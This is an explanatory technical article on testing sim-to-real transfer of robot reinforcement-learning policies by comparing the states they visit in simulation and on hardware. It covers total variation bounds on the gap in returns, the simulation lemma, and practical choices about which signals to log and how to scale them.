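# Comparing the states a policy visits in simulation and in reality as a test of sim-to-real transfer

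## What a state visitation distribution is and why it is compared

Sim-to-real transfer means training a controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers work this way because crashing a simulated robot costs almost nothing and thousands of copies can train at once. No simulation copies the world exactly, so a robot that walks well in simulation may stumble in reality. One test is to run the same controller in both environments, log the states it reaches, and compare how often each occurs. A state visitation distribution describes these frequencies formally, as the share of time a controller spends in each state of a given environment.

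### A walking robot, part by part

These controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to raise a numerical score. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained for Spot, a four-legged robot sold by Boston Dynamics. Its set-up is a convenient example for introducing the vocabulary.

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the height, tilt and speed of the body, the angles and speeds of the twelve joints, and which feet touch the ground. Sensors measure only part of this. The part that reaches the controller is the *observation*, which for Spot consists of body velocity, rotation rate, the direction of gravity, joint angles and speeds, the previous action and the commanded speed. The *policy*, a neural network, turns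 the observation into an *action* fifty times a second. Here the action is a target offset for each joint, and a simpler control law converts the targets into motor torques.

The next state depends on the *transition dynamics*, written P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A physics engine computes the next state in the simulator, while real physics determines it on the robot. The policy also receives a *reward* at each step. Spot's policy gained points for tracking the commanded speed and lost them for slipping feet, high torques and abrupt changes of action. A *rollout* is one run from a starting state. In training, Spot's rollouts ended after 20 seconds, at the edge of the terrain, or as soon as the body or a leg (other than the foot) hit the ground.

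Adding up the rewards of a rollout gives the *return*, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and fifty decisions a second, a reward two seconds away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

### Two ways to count visits

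Fix one policy and one environment, and let P(sₜ = s) be the chance that the robot is in state s at step t. Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023), in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard discounted definition:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so d is a probability distribution. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives a more physical interpretation. Suppose that after every step the robot carries on with probability γ, and someone returns it to the start with probability 1 − γ. Then d(s) is the fraction of time it spends in s over the long run. The paper also connects d to performance by showing that the expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the average reward over the states and actions visited.

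The other version drops the discount and averages over all time. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) describe this *stationary distribution* as the fraction of time an agent spends in each state, which under mild conditions does not depend on where the agent started. They argue that it is the right distribution for tasks without a natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, because a start state that never recurs should get no special weight. The same argument applies to a robot that patrols a warehouse all night.

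The discounted version fits better when a policy is judged by its discounted return, or when runs are short and start from a fixed pose. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) makes the related point that the stationary distribution is suitable for weighting errors in discounted values only as γ approaches 1. Many experimenters pool every logged time step with equal weight. This approximates the stationary distribution if the rollouts are much longer than the time the robot needs to settle into its gait. Otherwise, it mixes states from the start-up with states from the settled gait.

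Falls need careful treatment because they can end an episode. *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (2020) models the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the system enters and never leaves. This convention is harmless if later time steps are discounted, but otherwise it can ruin the comparison.

### A case worked by hand

As a simple example, a robot can be upright, stumbling or fallen. In the simulator, an upright robot stumbles at the next step with probability 0.1. A stumbling robot recovers with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls, and a fallen robot stays down. The real floor is more slippery, so an upright robot stumbles with probability 0.2, but the other transition probabilities are the same. Each run starts with the robot upright, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

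The restart reading turns the definition into a balance equation, in which d₀ is the distribution of starting states:

d(s′) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σₛ P(s′ | s) d(s)

In the simulator, the equation for stumbling is d(stumbling) = 0.9 × 0.1 × d(upright) = 0.09 d(upright). The equation for fallen is d(fallen) = 0.9 × [0.1 d(stumbling) + d(fallen)], which gives d(fallen) = 0.9 d(stumbling) = 0.081 d(upright). Since the three shares add up to one, d(upright) = 1/1.171, or 0.854. Replacing 0.1 with 0.2 and repeating these steps gives the real column.

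| State | Simulator | Real floor |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.854 | 0.745 |
| Stumbling | 0.077 | 0.134 |
| Fallen | 0.069 | 0.121 |

A single number for the difference is the *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₛ |p(s) − q(s)|

In this example the distance is 0.11, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An equivalent definition is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of states. In the example, that set is "upright". *Topological Characteristics for the Analysis of Vector Fields* (2026) applies this definition to the long-run behaviour of two dynamical systems. If every upright step earns one point, the expected return is 8.54 in the simulator and 7.45 on the floor.

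If we change only the discount, to γ = 0.99, the distance rises to 0.16 and the returns become 48.1 and 31.7, because the extra stumbles have more time to turn into falls. At γ = 0.999 the distance drops to 0.04. In the undiscounted limit it is exactly zero, because both robots eventually fall and stay down, so a tester who compared stationary distributions would report a perfect match. Testers can avoid this by discounting, or by standing the robot up after each fall and counting the restarts as part of the process.

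### Actions and transitions

The definition extends to pairs of state and action, μ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s. It also extends to triples of state, action and next state, ν(s, a, s′) = d(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

If a policy acts on the full state, comparing state-action pairs adds nothing to comparing states. The same policy runs in both environments, so the distance between the pair distributions equals the distance between the state distributions. Real logs hold only part of the state, however, so the actions carry information about the rest. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) similarly includes actions because they expose differences between the simulated and real motors, such as torque limits that vary with speed.

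Even in theory, comparing transition triples can reveal differences that comparing states misses. Liu and colleagues describe a ring of states and two policies, one that tends to step clockwise and one that tends to step counterclockwise by the same margin. Both visit every state equally often, but their transition distributions differ. Similarly, if a simulator reversed the sign of one motor, a single policy could move in opposite directions in simulation and in reality, which would change the transition distribution but not the state distribution. In the three-state example, the distance between transition distributions is 0.17, compared with 0.11 between state distributions. The first distance can never be smaller than the second.

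Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures*, tried to recover the Lorenz-63 system, a standard chaotic model with three equations, from data. When they fitted to the long-run state distribution, they took two of the equations as known, because that distribution cannot determine the whole system. They could learn all three by fitting to transition probabilities between regions of the state space instead.

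### Between the reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often run together. The *reality gap* is a difference between environments. Its dynamics part is the average divergence D between the simulated and real next-state distributions,

G_dyn = E over real (s, a) of D( P_sim(· | s, a) ‖ P_real(· | s, a) )

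and a matching term compares what the sensors report in the same state. The *performance gap* belongs to one policy: |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected return. The phrase "sim-to-real gap" is best avoided without a definition. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, use it for the difference in performance, while Miller and colleagues use it for the distance between data from the simulator and data from the robot.

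Errors in the simulator's dynamics affect the return by changing the states in which the robot collects rewards. An error changes the next state slightly, the policy then acts from that slightly different state, and the deviations build up over the rollout until the robot spends its time in different states from those it visited in simulation. Daoudi and colleagues add that training can also exploit the simulator's flaws, and so may produce a policy whose excellent simulated trajectories are impossible to reproduce on the real system.

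Neither link in this chain always holds. A policy that corrects its own deviations can visit nearly the same states even when the simulator's physics is quite wrong, which is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact simulator is neither achievable nor necessary. *Domain randomization* relies on this by training the policy in many varied versions of the simulator so that it tolerates the conditions it meets in reality. Miller and colleagues varied ground friction, terrain and body mass, and gave the simulated robot random pushes. Dao and Fern point out that the method makes the policy robust to the gap between simulation and reality without narrowing it, and that performance suffers somewhat if the variation is too wide.

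The state visitation distributions in simulation and reality can differ without any loss of return, because the reward may ignore the difference. For example, a robot might lean slightly left in simulation and slightly right in reality, yet earn the same reward. Theorems put an upper limit on how much return can be lost for a given distance between the distributions.

### Why not compare the runs step by step?

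The obvious alternative is to compare a simulated run directly with a real one. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the usual measure, the *offline replay error*, which is computed by feeding the actions recorded on the robot into the simulator and averaging the squared distance between the simulated and real states over all time steps. This takes little effort and works well for an arm bolted to a table. It works poorly for a legged robot because replay removes the feedback that keeps the robot upright, and even with feedback the two runs soon diverge.

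The reason is that small differences in the starting state can grow quickly. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that in a chaotic system, an initial difference δ grows roughly as δe^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, marks the horizon beyond which predicting the state becomes pointless. Better instruments help very little, because matching the starting poses ten times more precisely delays the same divergence by only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

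A tiny change in starting state can greatly alter the path of a trained walker. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) ran a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulated walking task and changed the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees. The runs diverged markedly after 50 steps. All three training algorithms they tried produced chaotic motion in the walking and running tasks, though two of the three gave stable motion in simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Because both runs in the torso experiment used the same simulator, comparing them step by step would have shown a large simulation error where none existed.

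Comparing distributions largely avoids this problem, since two trajectories can separate completely and still pass through the same states equally often. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) explains this by distinguishing two dynamical systems, one that moves points and one that moves probability distributions. The second can be stable even when the first is chaotic, just as climate can be stable although weather is chaotic.

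Dao and Fern measured the practical benefit of matching distributions. They set six joint parameters for friction and rotor inertia in a simulated Go2, a small four-legged robot made by Unitree, and tried to recover the values from 64 four-second rollouts. With clean data, time-aligned matching was almost exact, while distribution matching was slightly off and estimated a calf friction of 0.1 as 0.116, for example. They then added random torques and shifted the logs by up to a tenth of a second, as real hardware might. At the highest noise level, the average error was 18.7% for distribution matching and 86.3% for time-aligned matching of the same signals. Time-aligned matching still had an error of 37.8% when it also used the body's true position and velocity. The time shift puts any method that depends on alignment at a disadvantage, but real logs have such shifts too.

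Resetting the simulator to the robot's measured state every few steps would stop the divergence. This requires measuring the full state, usually with a motion-capture system. Miller and colleagues note that foot contact depends on body height, which Spot's onboard sensors do not measure directly.

Comparing distributions assumes that long runs settle into the same pattern wherever they start. A robot that sometimes trots and sometimes gets stuck in a limp breaks that assumption. The comparison also needs plenty of data. Young and Pugeault found that total reward varied widely between almost identical starts as well, so one rollout in simulation and one in reality prove little.

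The definitions leave several decisions to the tester. The full state can't be measured, so the tester must choose which signals to record and which starting conditions to use. The tester must also choose a distance. Total variation is easy to compute with three states but infeasible to estimate directly with thirty continuous signals, so practitioners then use other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy. Two batches of runs from the same robot will also differ somewhat, so the tester must decide how large a distance indicates a problem with the simulator. If the distance is small, the tester must still decide what that implies about how the robot will perform and whether it is safe to run.

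## What a match establishes about performance

The reward function is part of the task and stays the same when a policy moves from the simulator to the robot, so any performance gap must come from a difference in how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action. The distance between the simulated and real visitation distributions can therefore be used to calculate an upper bound on the gap.

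### From visits to return

Let μ_sim and μ_real be the state-action visitation distributions of one policy in the simulator and on the real system, and let the reward r(s, a) lie between 0 and 1. The expected return is the average reward over all visits, divided by 1 − γ. Subtracting the two returns gives

J_sim − J_real = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [μ_sim(s, a) − μ_real(s, a)] r(s, a)

The bracket is positive for the pairs that the policy visits more often in simulation and negative for the pairs that it visits more often in reality. The worst reward function for this comparison pays 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else. The sum is then the total excess of one distribution over the other, which is the total variation. The same argument works with the roles swapped, so

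|J_sim − J_real| ≤ TV(μ_sim, μ_real) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns the full reward at every step has a return of 100. A total variation of 0.05 therefore limits the loss to 5 points.

This limit is the tightest possible without knowing more about the reward. The robot that was upright, stumbling or fallen reaches it. At γ = 0.9, its visitation distributions in simulation and reality were 0.109 apart, and its returns, with a reward of one point per upright step, differed by 1.09. If the reward were equal across the states whose visitation differs, the difference in returns would be far below the limit.

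Because the inequality holds for every reward between 0 and 1, a single measurement also covers reward functions written later, as long as they use only the recorded signals. If the logs leave out foot slip, for example, a small distance does not limit the loss from a slip penalty.

The inequality also gives a minimum distance between the visitation distributions when the returns differ. If the returns are 80 and 70 at γ = 0.99, the distance must be at least 0.10. A tester who measures a smaller distance has probably left out a signal that the reward uses, or has too few runs.

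The same argument works without the discount when testers weight every logged step equally. For runs of T steps, the total rewards differ by at most T times the total variation. A 20-second run at 50 decisions a second has 1,000 steps, so with a total variation of 0.05, the total reward can fall by at most 50 points out of 1,000.

### When the reward depends on the next state

Some rewards depend on where the robot lands, for example a penalty for each fall. Daoudi and colleagues allow for this by writing the reward as r(s, a, s′), and they prove two lower limits on the real return. Their first proposition uses state visitation d:

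J_real ≥ J_sim − 2R_max/(1 − γ) × [ TV(d_sim, d_real) + E over simulated (s, a) of TV( P_sim(· | s, a), P_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Their second uses transition visitation ν, which counts triples (s, a, s′):

J_real ≥ J_sim − 2R_max/(1 − γ) × TV(ν_sim, ν_real)

The first proposition adds the average one-step difference in dynamics because the reward can depend on the next state. Two robots may take the same action in the same pose equally often, yet one may fall more often as a result and receive more penalties. The second proposition doesn't need this term because each triple includes the next state, so the average reward over triples equals the return. The first proposition doesn't need it either if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

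The second limit is never looser than the first, because the distance between the transition distributions is at most the distance between the state distributions plus the average one-step difference. It is also easier to use, since ordinary logs already contain the triples. To estimate the one-step difference directly, a tester would have to put the real robot in the same state many times and repeat the same action. Daoudi and colleagues chose the second form for a similar reason, and used it to build a penalty that keeps a policy close, during training, to transitions seen on the target system.

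The constant 2R_max is larger than necessary for rewards between 0 and 1. The proof multiplies the largest absolute reward by the summed absolute difference, which is twice the total variation. This gives the right constant if rewards can range from −R_max to R_max. For a quantity between 0 and M, the constant is M, and *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses this tighter version. A tester who copied the larger constant would report a possible loss of 10 points when the correct figure is 5.

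### Why a small one-step error guarantees less

An older approach assumes that the simulator is accurate, in the sense that for every state and action, the simulated and real next-state distributions differ by at most ε in total variation. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, describe the resulting theorem, the *simulation lemma*, as perhaps the first theoretical result on transfer in reinforcement learning.

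The balance equation for visitation leads to it in a few lines. Write dP for the distribution of the state one step after d, with the policy choosing the actions. If both environments have the same start states, then

d_sim − d_real = γ (d_sim P_sim − d_real P_real) = γ d_sim (P_sim − P_real) + γ (d_sim − d_real) P_real

The first term on the right is new error from the latest step, and its total variation is at most γε. The second is old error carried forward. Passing two distributions through the same dynamics can never move them further apart, so its total variation is at most γ times the distance we started with. Calling that distance Δ, we have Δ ≤ γε + γΔ, and therefore

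TV(d_sim, d_real) ≤ γε / (1 − γ)

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) states this limit and a slightly larger one, ε/(1 − γ), for transition visitation, which includes one more step of error. If the start-state distributions also differ, the total variation distance between them adds to the limit in full. Tangri and Calliess include a separate term for this difference in their bound on expected cost.

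With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the distance between the state distributions is 0.99. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so even when a simulator is 99% right at every step, the bound guarantees almost nothing about where the robot will spend its time. The corresponding limit on lost return is 99 points out of 100. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which studies driving policies whose observations differ between simulator and road, explains why such bounds contain 1/(1 − γ) twice. One factor comes from adding up reward over the run, and the other from the drift in which states the policy visits.

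Part of this pessimism is an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument adds a fresh error of ε at every step, until it has misplaced more than the entire probability. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps the total variation is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Averaging over time with the discount weights gives

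TV(d_sim, d_real) ≤ γε / (1 − γ + γε)

In the same case, the limit is 0.4975, or about 49.75 points of return. Lobel and Parr also prove that no tighter limit is possible, using an example with two states. In one environment, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever. In the other, it has probability ε at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. When ε is 0.01, this has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801, which roughly halves the return.

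So even the best possible theorem cannot rule out losing half the return when the error is 1% per step. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 points this way, an engineer would need a one-step error below about 0.0005 in every state, which few people could verify for a robot in contact with the ground.

Real policies usually do better than the theorem's worst case because they correct their deviations. Suppose an upright robot stumbles with probability 0.10 per step in simulation and 0.11 on the real floor, and a stumbling robot recovers with probability 0.9 per step in both and otherwise keeps stumbling. The one-step error is again 0.01, but if each run starts upright, the two visitation distributions are only 0.009 apart at γ = 0.99. The theorem has to allow for deviations that are never corrected, whereas logs from the robot include the effects of any corrections. This is the main argument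 for measuring visitation directly.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, found the same contrast in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. Copying the expert's action in each state gives an error bound that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², and they give an example where the error does grow that fast. Matching the expert's visitation gives a bound that grows with 1/(1 − γ). They found the same difference between simulators fitted step by step and simulators fitted to visitation. At γ = 0.99 the factors are 10,000 and 100. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of matching visitation, since a visitation distance of 0.05 is much harder to achieve than a one-step error of 0.05. The measured visitation distance already includes the accumulated effect of one-step errors, which accounts for the other factor of 100.

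This compounding also occurs outside robotics. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies dialogue agents trained against a language model that plays the user. The state is the conversation so far, and a one-step error occurs when the simulated user replies differently from a person, such as by accepting a badly flawed edit that a real user would reject. For a conversation of H turns with the same error at each turn, the paper's upper bound on the performance gap grows as H(H + 1)/2, so going from 10 turns to 20 raises the bound from 55 units to 210.

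A one-step error can also be averaged over visited states instead of taken as the maximum over all states, but this helps only if the tester measures it in the states the policy visits. Xu (2026), in *A Doeblin-Anchored Contrastive Chart for Learning Markov Transition Kernels*, makes this coverage an explicit condition for carrying a one-step error over to long-run visitation. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) raises a practical version of the problem. Data from normal operation limit the error during recovery only if they include the states the agent passes through while recovering, which a smooth run avoids.

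### A match in states can hide different dynamics

Suppose a robot is either standing or down and makes one decision per second. In simulation, it falls with probability 0.01 per step when standing and gets up with probability 0.19 per step when down. In reality, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.38. The long-run share of time spent down is the fall probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities, which is 0.01/0.20 in simulation and 0.02/0.40 in reality. Both equal 5%, so the long-run state distributions match exactly.

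The real robot nevertheless falls twice as often as the simulated one, about 68 times an hour compared with 34, and gets up twice as fast. These differences appear in the transition visitation distributions.

| Transition | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standing → standing | 0.9405 | 0.9310 |
| Standing → down | 0.0095 | 0.0190 |
| Down → standing | 0.0095 | 0.0190 |
| Down → down | 0.0405 | 0.0310 |

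The two middle rows are each 0.0095 higher in reality, so the total variation distance is 0.019. A tester could easily dismiss this distance, which is small because falls are rare in both environments, but the ratio between the fall rates is far more alarming.

Discounting would hardly have helped, since the discounted shares of time spent down are 4.8% and 4.9% if every run starts with the robot standing and γ = 0.99. A fuller record of the state might have helped, because a robot that falls more often also spends more time in mid-fall, which would appear in a log of body height and speed.

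Whether the difference affects the return depends on the reward. If each standing step earns a point, the returns are equal when the robot starts in its long-run mix of states. If each step earns a point unless it ends in a new fall, the returns at γ = 0.99 are 99.05 and 98.10, a gap of 0.95 points. Comparing state visitation alone would wrongly predict no gap in this second case. The transition distance allows a gap of up to 1.9 points.

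Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer*, give an exact formula that explains the equal returns in the first case. It requires the same distribution of start states in both environments:

J_real − J_sim = E over real rollouts of Σₜ γᵗ [ rₜ + γ V_sim(sₜ₊₁) − Q_sim(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here V_sim(s) is the expected return in the simulator from state s, and Q_sim(s, a) is the expected return after first taking action a in that state. The bracket measures how much better or worse each real transition turned out than the simulator predicts on average. For the falling robot, V_sim is 4.8 points higher when it is standing than when it is down. The extra 0.01 chance of falling loses about 0.048 points per step while the robot stands, and the extra 0.19 chance of getting up gains about 0.90 points per step while it is down. The robot stands 19 times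 as often as it lies down, so the loss and the gain cancel exactly.

The formula is also practical, as its inventors note, because a tester can estimate V_sim and Q_sim from unlimited simulated data and needs only a few real rollouts for the average. However, the result holds for only one reward function, and two large errors that cancel under that reward may not cancel under another.

### Equal returns and equal visits

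The inequality gives only an upper bound on the difference in returns. Even when the total variation is 1, the returns can be equal if the reward doesn't depend on what differs, as with the robot that leaned left in simulation and right in reality. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check for a loss in performance, but it doesn't prove there is one.

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) describe a similar case in which a television plays static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static still gives the correct value for every policy, but it does badly on any measure that compares complete trajectories. They argue that a simulator's limited capacity should be used for the dynamics that affect value. The same reasoning suggests that testers should leave irrelevant signals out of the comparison,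 although which signals are irrelevant depends on the rewards they want the result to cover.

Agreement in returns is even weaker evidence. Dann and colleagues rank four things a simulator might get right: the distribution of whole trajectories, the one-step dynamics, the value of every policy, and the value of the best policy. Each implies the next, but the reverse is generally false. Two environments can have the same best achievable value but no near-optimal policies in common. Within a single environment, several policies may also share the best value, so comparing returns can't distinguish them. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (Wei, 2026) develops special statistical methods for this situation.

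Equal visitation doesn't identify the policy either, as the clockwise and counterclockwise policies on the ring showed. Different policies can also visit the same states in different environments. If the real motors are half as strong as the simulated ones, a policy that doubles every command could reproduce the simulated motion exactly.

Recording the actions removes much of this ambiguity, because the policy's action probabilities in any visited state are μ(s, a)/d(s). But the recorded actions don't show what the policy would do in states that never occurred. Two versions of a network may produce the same walk on a flat floor but react quite differently to a shove. If an engineer loads the wrong version onto the robot, they can't detect the mistake from logs of a test in which nothing disturbs the robot.

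### The policy, start states and commands tested

Every limit in this section applies to one fixed policy. A close match for a slow, careful gait is no evidence about a sprint in the same simulator, because a sprint takes the robot through states the careful gait never visits. Dann and colleagues point out more generally that matching one policy's trajectories may not recover the true dynamics in states that policy rarely or never visits.

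This dependence on the policy was plain in an experiment by Wagenmaker and colleagues, who trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck. The policy that solved the task in simulation failed in all six real trials. They also used the simulator to train exploratory policies to interact with the puck in varied ways, and these transferred well enough to gather useful real data. A policy learned from that data succeeded in all six trials. They did not compare visitation distributions, but the simulator was accurate enough to train policies for exploration, though not to train one that solved the real task directly.

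A test result no longer applies after retraining, because the retrained policy can exploit further flaws in the simulator. Dann and colleagues observe that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly. An earlier policy that never used that transition would have matched reality. Testers need to repeat the comparison after each round of training, even if the simulator hasn't changed.

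A match establishes that the policy performs about as well in reality as it did in simulation, but not that it is good by real standards. Lobel and Parr show that the policy's shortfall from the best real policy is at most the sum of two gaps between simulated and real performance, one for the policy trained in simulation and one for the best real policy. A tester can measure the gap for the trained policy, but measuring the other would require already having the best real policy, in which case the simulator would be unnecessary.

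Start states and commands restrict the result in the same way. If all test runs begin from a standing pose on a dry floor, the limit applies only to runs that begin there. The mix of commands matters even when the test includes all of them. Suppose the log includes each run's fixed commanded speed, and both environments use the same mix of speeds. The overall total variation distance is then the average of the distances at each speed, weighted by how often that speed occurs. With twenty equally common speeds, an overall distance of 0.05 could mean a distance of 0.05 at every speed, or a perfect match at nineteen speeds and no overlap at the twentieth. In the second case, a customer who ran the robot only at the twentieth speed might lose the entire return. Reporting the distance separately for each command would reveal this, but each estimate would be based on fewer rollouts.

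## Choosing what to record and collecting the rollouts

A tester can compare only quantities that are logged in both simulation and reality and mean the same thing in both. A real robot's sensors measure only part of the state, so the robot's log limits which quantities can be compared.

Columns with the same name in the simulated and real logs can still define a quantity differently. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial machines, replayed 1,155 recorded episodes of a UR3, a small six-joint arm, in a simulator that used the real arm's log format. The joint angles differed by 3.65 degrees on average and the tool's position by about 13 mm, but the median error in the tool's orientation was 149 degrees (2,605 milliradians). Six joint errors of a few degrees each can turn the tool by little more than 20 degrees in total, so the two logs probably define orientation differently. A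 distance between simulated and real states computed from that column would mostly reflect the difference in definitions. One way to catch this is to put the real and simulated robots in the same few known poses and compare every column.

### Which signals to record

For a legged robot, the easiest signals to compare are joint positions, joint velocities and the policy's actions. Dao and Fern used all three, as did Miller and colleagues. Pooling the time steps discards their order, but including velocities keeps some of the information about movement. Dao and Fern left out joint accelerations because these were too noisy both in simulation and in reality.

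Joint signals don't show where the body is. A robot that drifts sideways can move its joints in nearly the same way as one that walks straight. Dao and Fern had no motion-capture system, so they measured the real robot's final position by hand, to within about 5 cm.

Outside cameras can supply the missing positions, and they are often the only source for objects the robot handles. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators without a policy by rolling a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes. The cubes' positions were recorded after five seconds, in 16 real trials and 16 copies of each simulated scene. The simulators were then scored by the least average distance the simulated cubes would have to move to land on the real positions, which is a Wasserstein distance. It was 2.5 cm for the ManiSkill simulator and 4.0 cm for MJX. The same measurement would work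 for objects a robot pushes, but a snapshot at five seconds leaves out the path each object took. Outside cameras also can't measure motor torque.

The upper limit on lost return covers only rewards that depend on the recorded signals, so testers should record whatever the reward uses. Often they can't record it directly. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated rewards and termination rules may use information that is unavailable on the real system, such as exact collisions. Spot's reward penalised slipping feet and hard footfalls, and both penalties depend on knowing when a foot touches the ground. Testers can estimate such quantities from the robot's onboard signals and apply the same estimator to the simulated signals, even though the true value is available in simulation, so that the two estimates contain similar errors.

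Success scores need the same care. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), a real trial earned 0.25 if the object slipped from the gripper, but the scale for simulated trials had only 0, 0.5 and 1. The paper's method corrects for average differences of this kind, but a tester who compared the two sets of scores directly could find a gap between identical runs.

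### Camera images

Testers run the simulated and real images through a neural network and compare the features it computes. Comparing the images pixel by pixel is of little use, since a slight shift of the camera changes most of the pixels. Aljalbout and colleagues list two common scores for comparing features, the Fréchet and kernel inception distances, which use a network pretrained on other images. Such a network may respond to lighting that has no effect on the policy, yet barely register a small object that the policy needs to find.

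Features from the policy's own network avoid some of this problem. *REALM* (2025), a benchmark for robot manipulation, replayed the same trajectory in reality and simulation and compared the policy's attention maps, which show how heavily its network weighs each part of an image. The maps were largely similar. However, the maps can match even when the network computes different things from the same part of the image.

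*X-Sim* (2025) collects camera images from real rollouts, including failed ones, pairs them with simulated views of the same robot trajectories, and trains the network to give both images in a pair similar features. This may improve transfer, but it makes those features a poor test of the simulator, because training has removed the difference the tester wants to measure. A tester should at least use new images and also compare the joint signals.

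### Pairs of successive states

Recording each state together with the next one can reveal differences that state frequencies miss. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes this limitation of state frequencies for programs that imitate an expert. Pairs also help when the sensors don't measure part of the state, because a hidden difference, such as an unexpected load, often affects what happens next.

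The next joint position adds little when the log already includes joint velocities, because at 50 readings a second it is almost exactly the current position plus the velocity times 0.02 seconds. The next velocity is more useful because the acceleration can be calculated from it, but this brings back the noise that led Dao and Fern to leave accelerations out. If each velocity reading has an independent error of about 0.05 radians per second, the acceleration calculated from two successive readings has an error of about 3.5 radians per second squared. Pairing states a tenth of a second apart cuts this error to 0.7 but blurs brief events such as a footfall.

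### Scaling the signals

Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD, a distance based on similarities between pairs of samples) depend on units. A knee's angle might vary by half a radian during a run while its speed varies by 20 radians per second. Without scaling, the speed would account for nearly all of the distance.

Dao and Fern scaled each signal to lie between −1 and 1, using hardware data to set the shift and scale. They applied the same conversion to every simulated sample and kept it fixed while they adjusted the simulator.

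Suppose the real knee swings through 0.8 radians and the simulated knee through 0.4, with the same pattern. If the tester scales each log by its own range, both signals run from −1 to 1 and the difference disappears. Scaling both logs by the range of the real data preserves it.

Scaling both logs by the simulated range causes a different problem. If the real robot swings 0.8 radians, a simulated swing of 1.6 has twice the error of a simulated swing of 0.4, but half the scaled distance, because its error is divided by a range four times as wide. Anyone tuning the simulator could therefore reduce the distance by exaggerating the simulated robot's motion. A scale computed from the real data prevents this because it stays the same for every version of the simulator.

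A single faulty reading can distort a scale based on the minimum and maximum, so the 1st and 99th percentiles of the real data are safer. A joint that hardly moves also needs a lower limit on its scale, or its sensor noise will count as much as another joint's full range of motion.

### Setting up comparable runs

Before collecting any data, the tester should freeze the policy so that both environments use the same network weights, observation processing and rule for choosing actions. Training often adds random noise to the actions, and leaving it on in only one environment would create a difference unrelated to physics. *DeepInsight II* (2026) describes a useful record-keeping system in which each simulated rollout and its three hardware trials share an identifier tied to the same saved policy, reference motion and metric definitions.

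The simulator's settings should stay fixed too. If domain randomization is still on, the simulated states come from many robots with different masses on different floors, and they will probably spread more widely than those of the one real robot.

The next step is to match the start states and commands. A simple way is to start the simulated and real robots from a standing pose and send them the same commands with the same timing. Training resets are usually unsuitable as start states. For example, some of Spot's training episodes began with the body moving at up to 1.5 m/s and the joints in motion, which nobody can reproduce on the hardware.

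Manipulation tasks are harder because someone has to put the objects in the right place. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested policies that packed a plush toy, threaded a rope through a clip and pushed a T-shaped block. In the simulator, they generated a fixed grid of 20 start positions for the toy, 27 for the rope and 16 for the block. For each real trial, their software overlaid the simulated scene on the live camera picture, and an operator moved the object until the two lined up. They also fixed the cameras' white balance and exposure.

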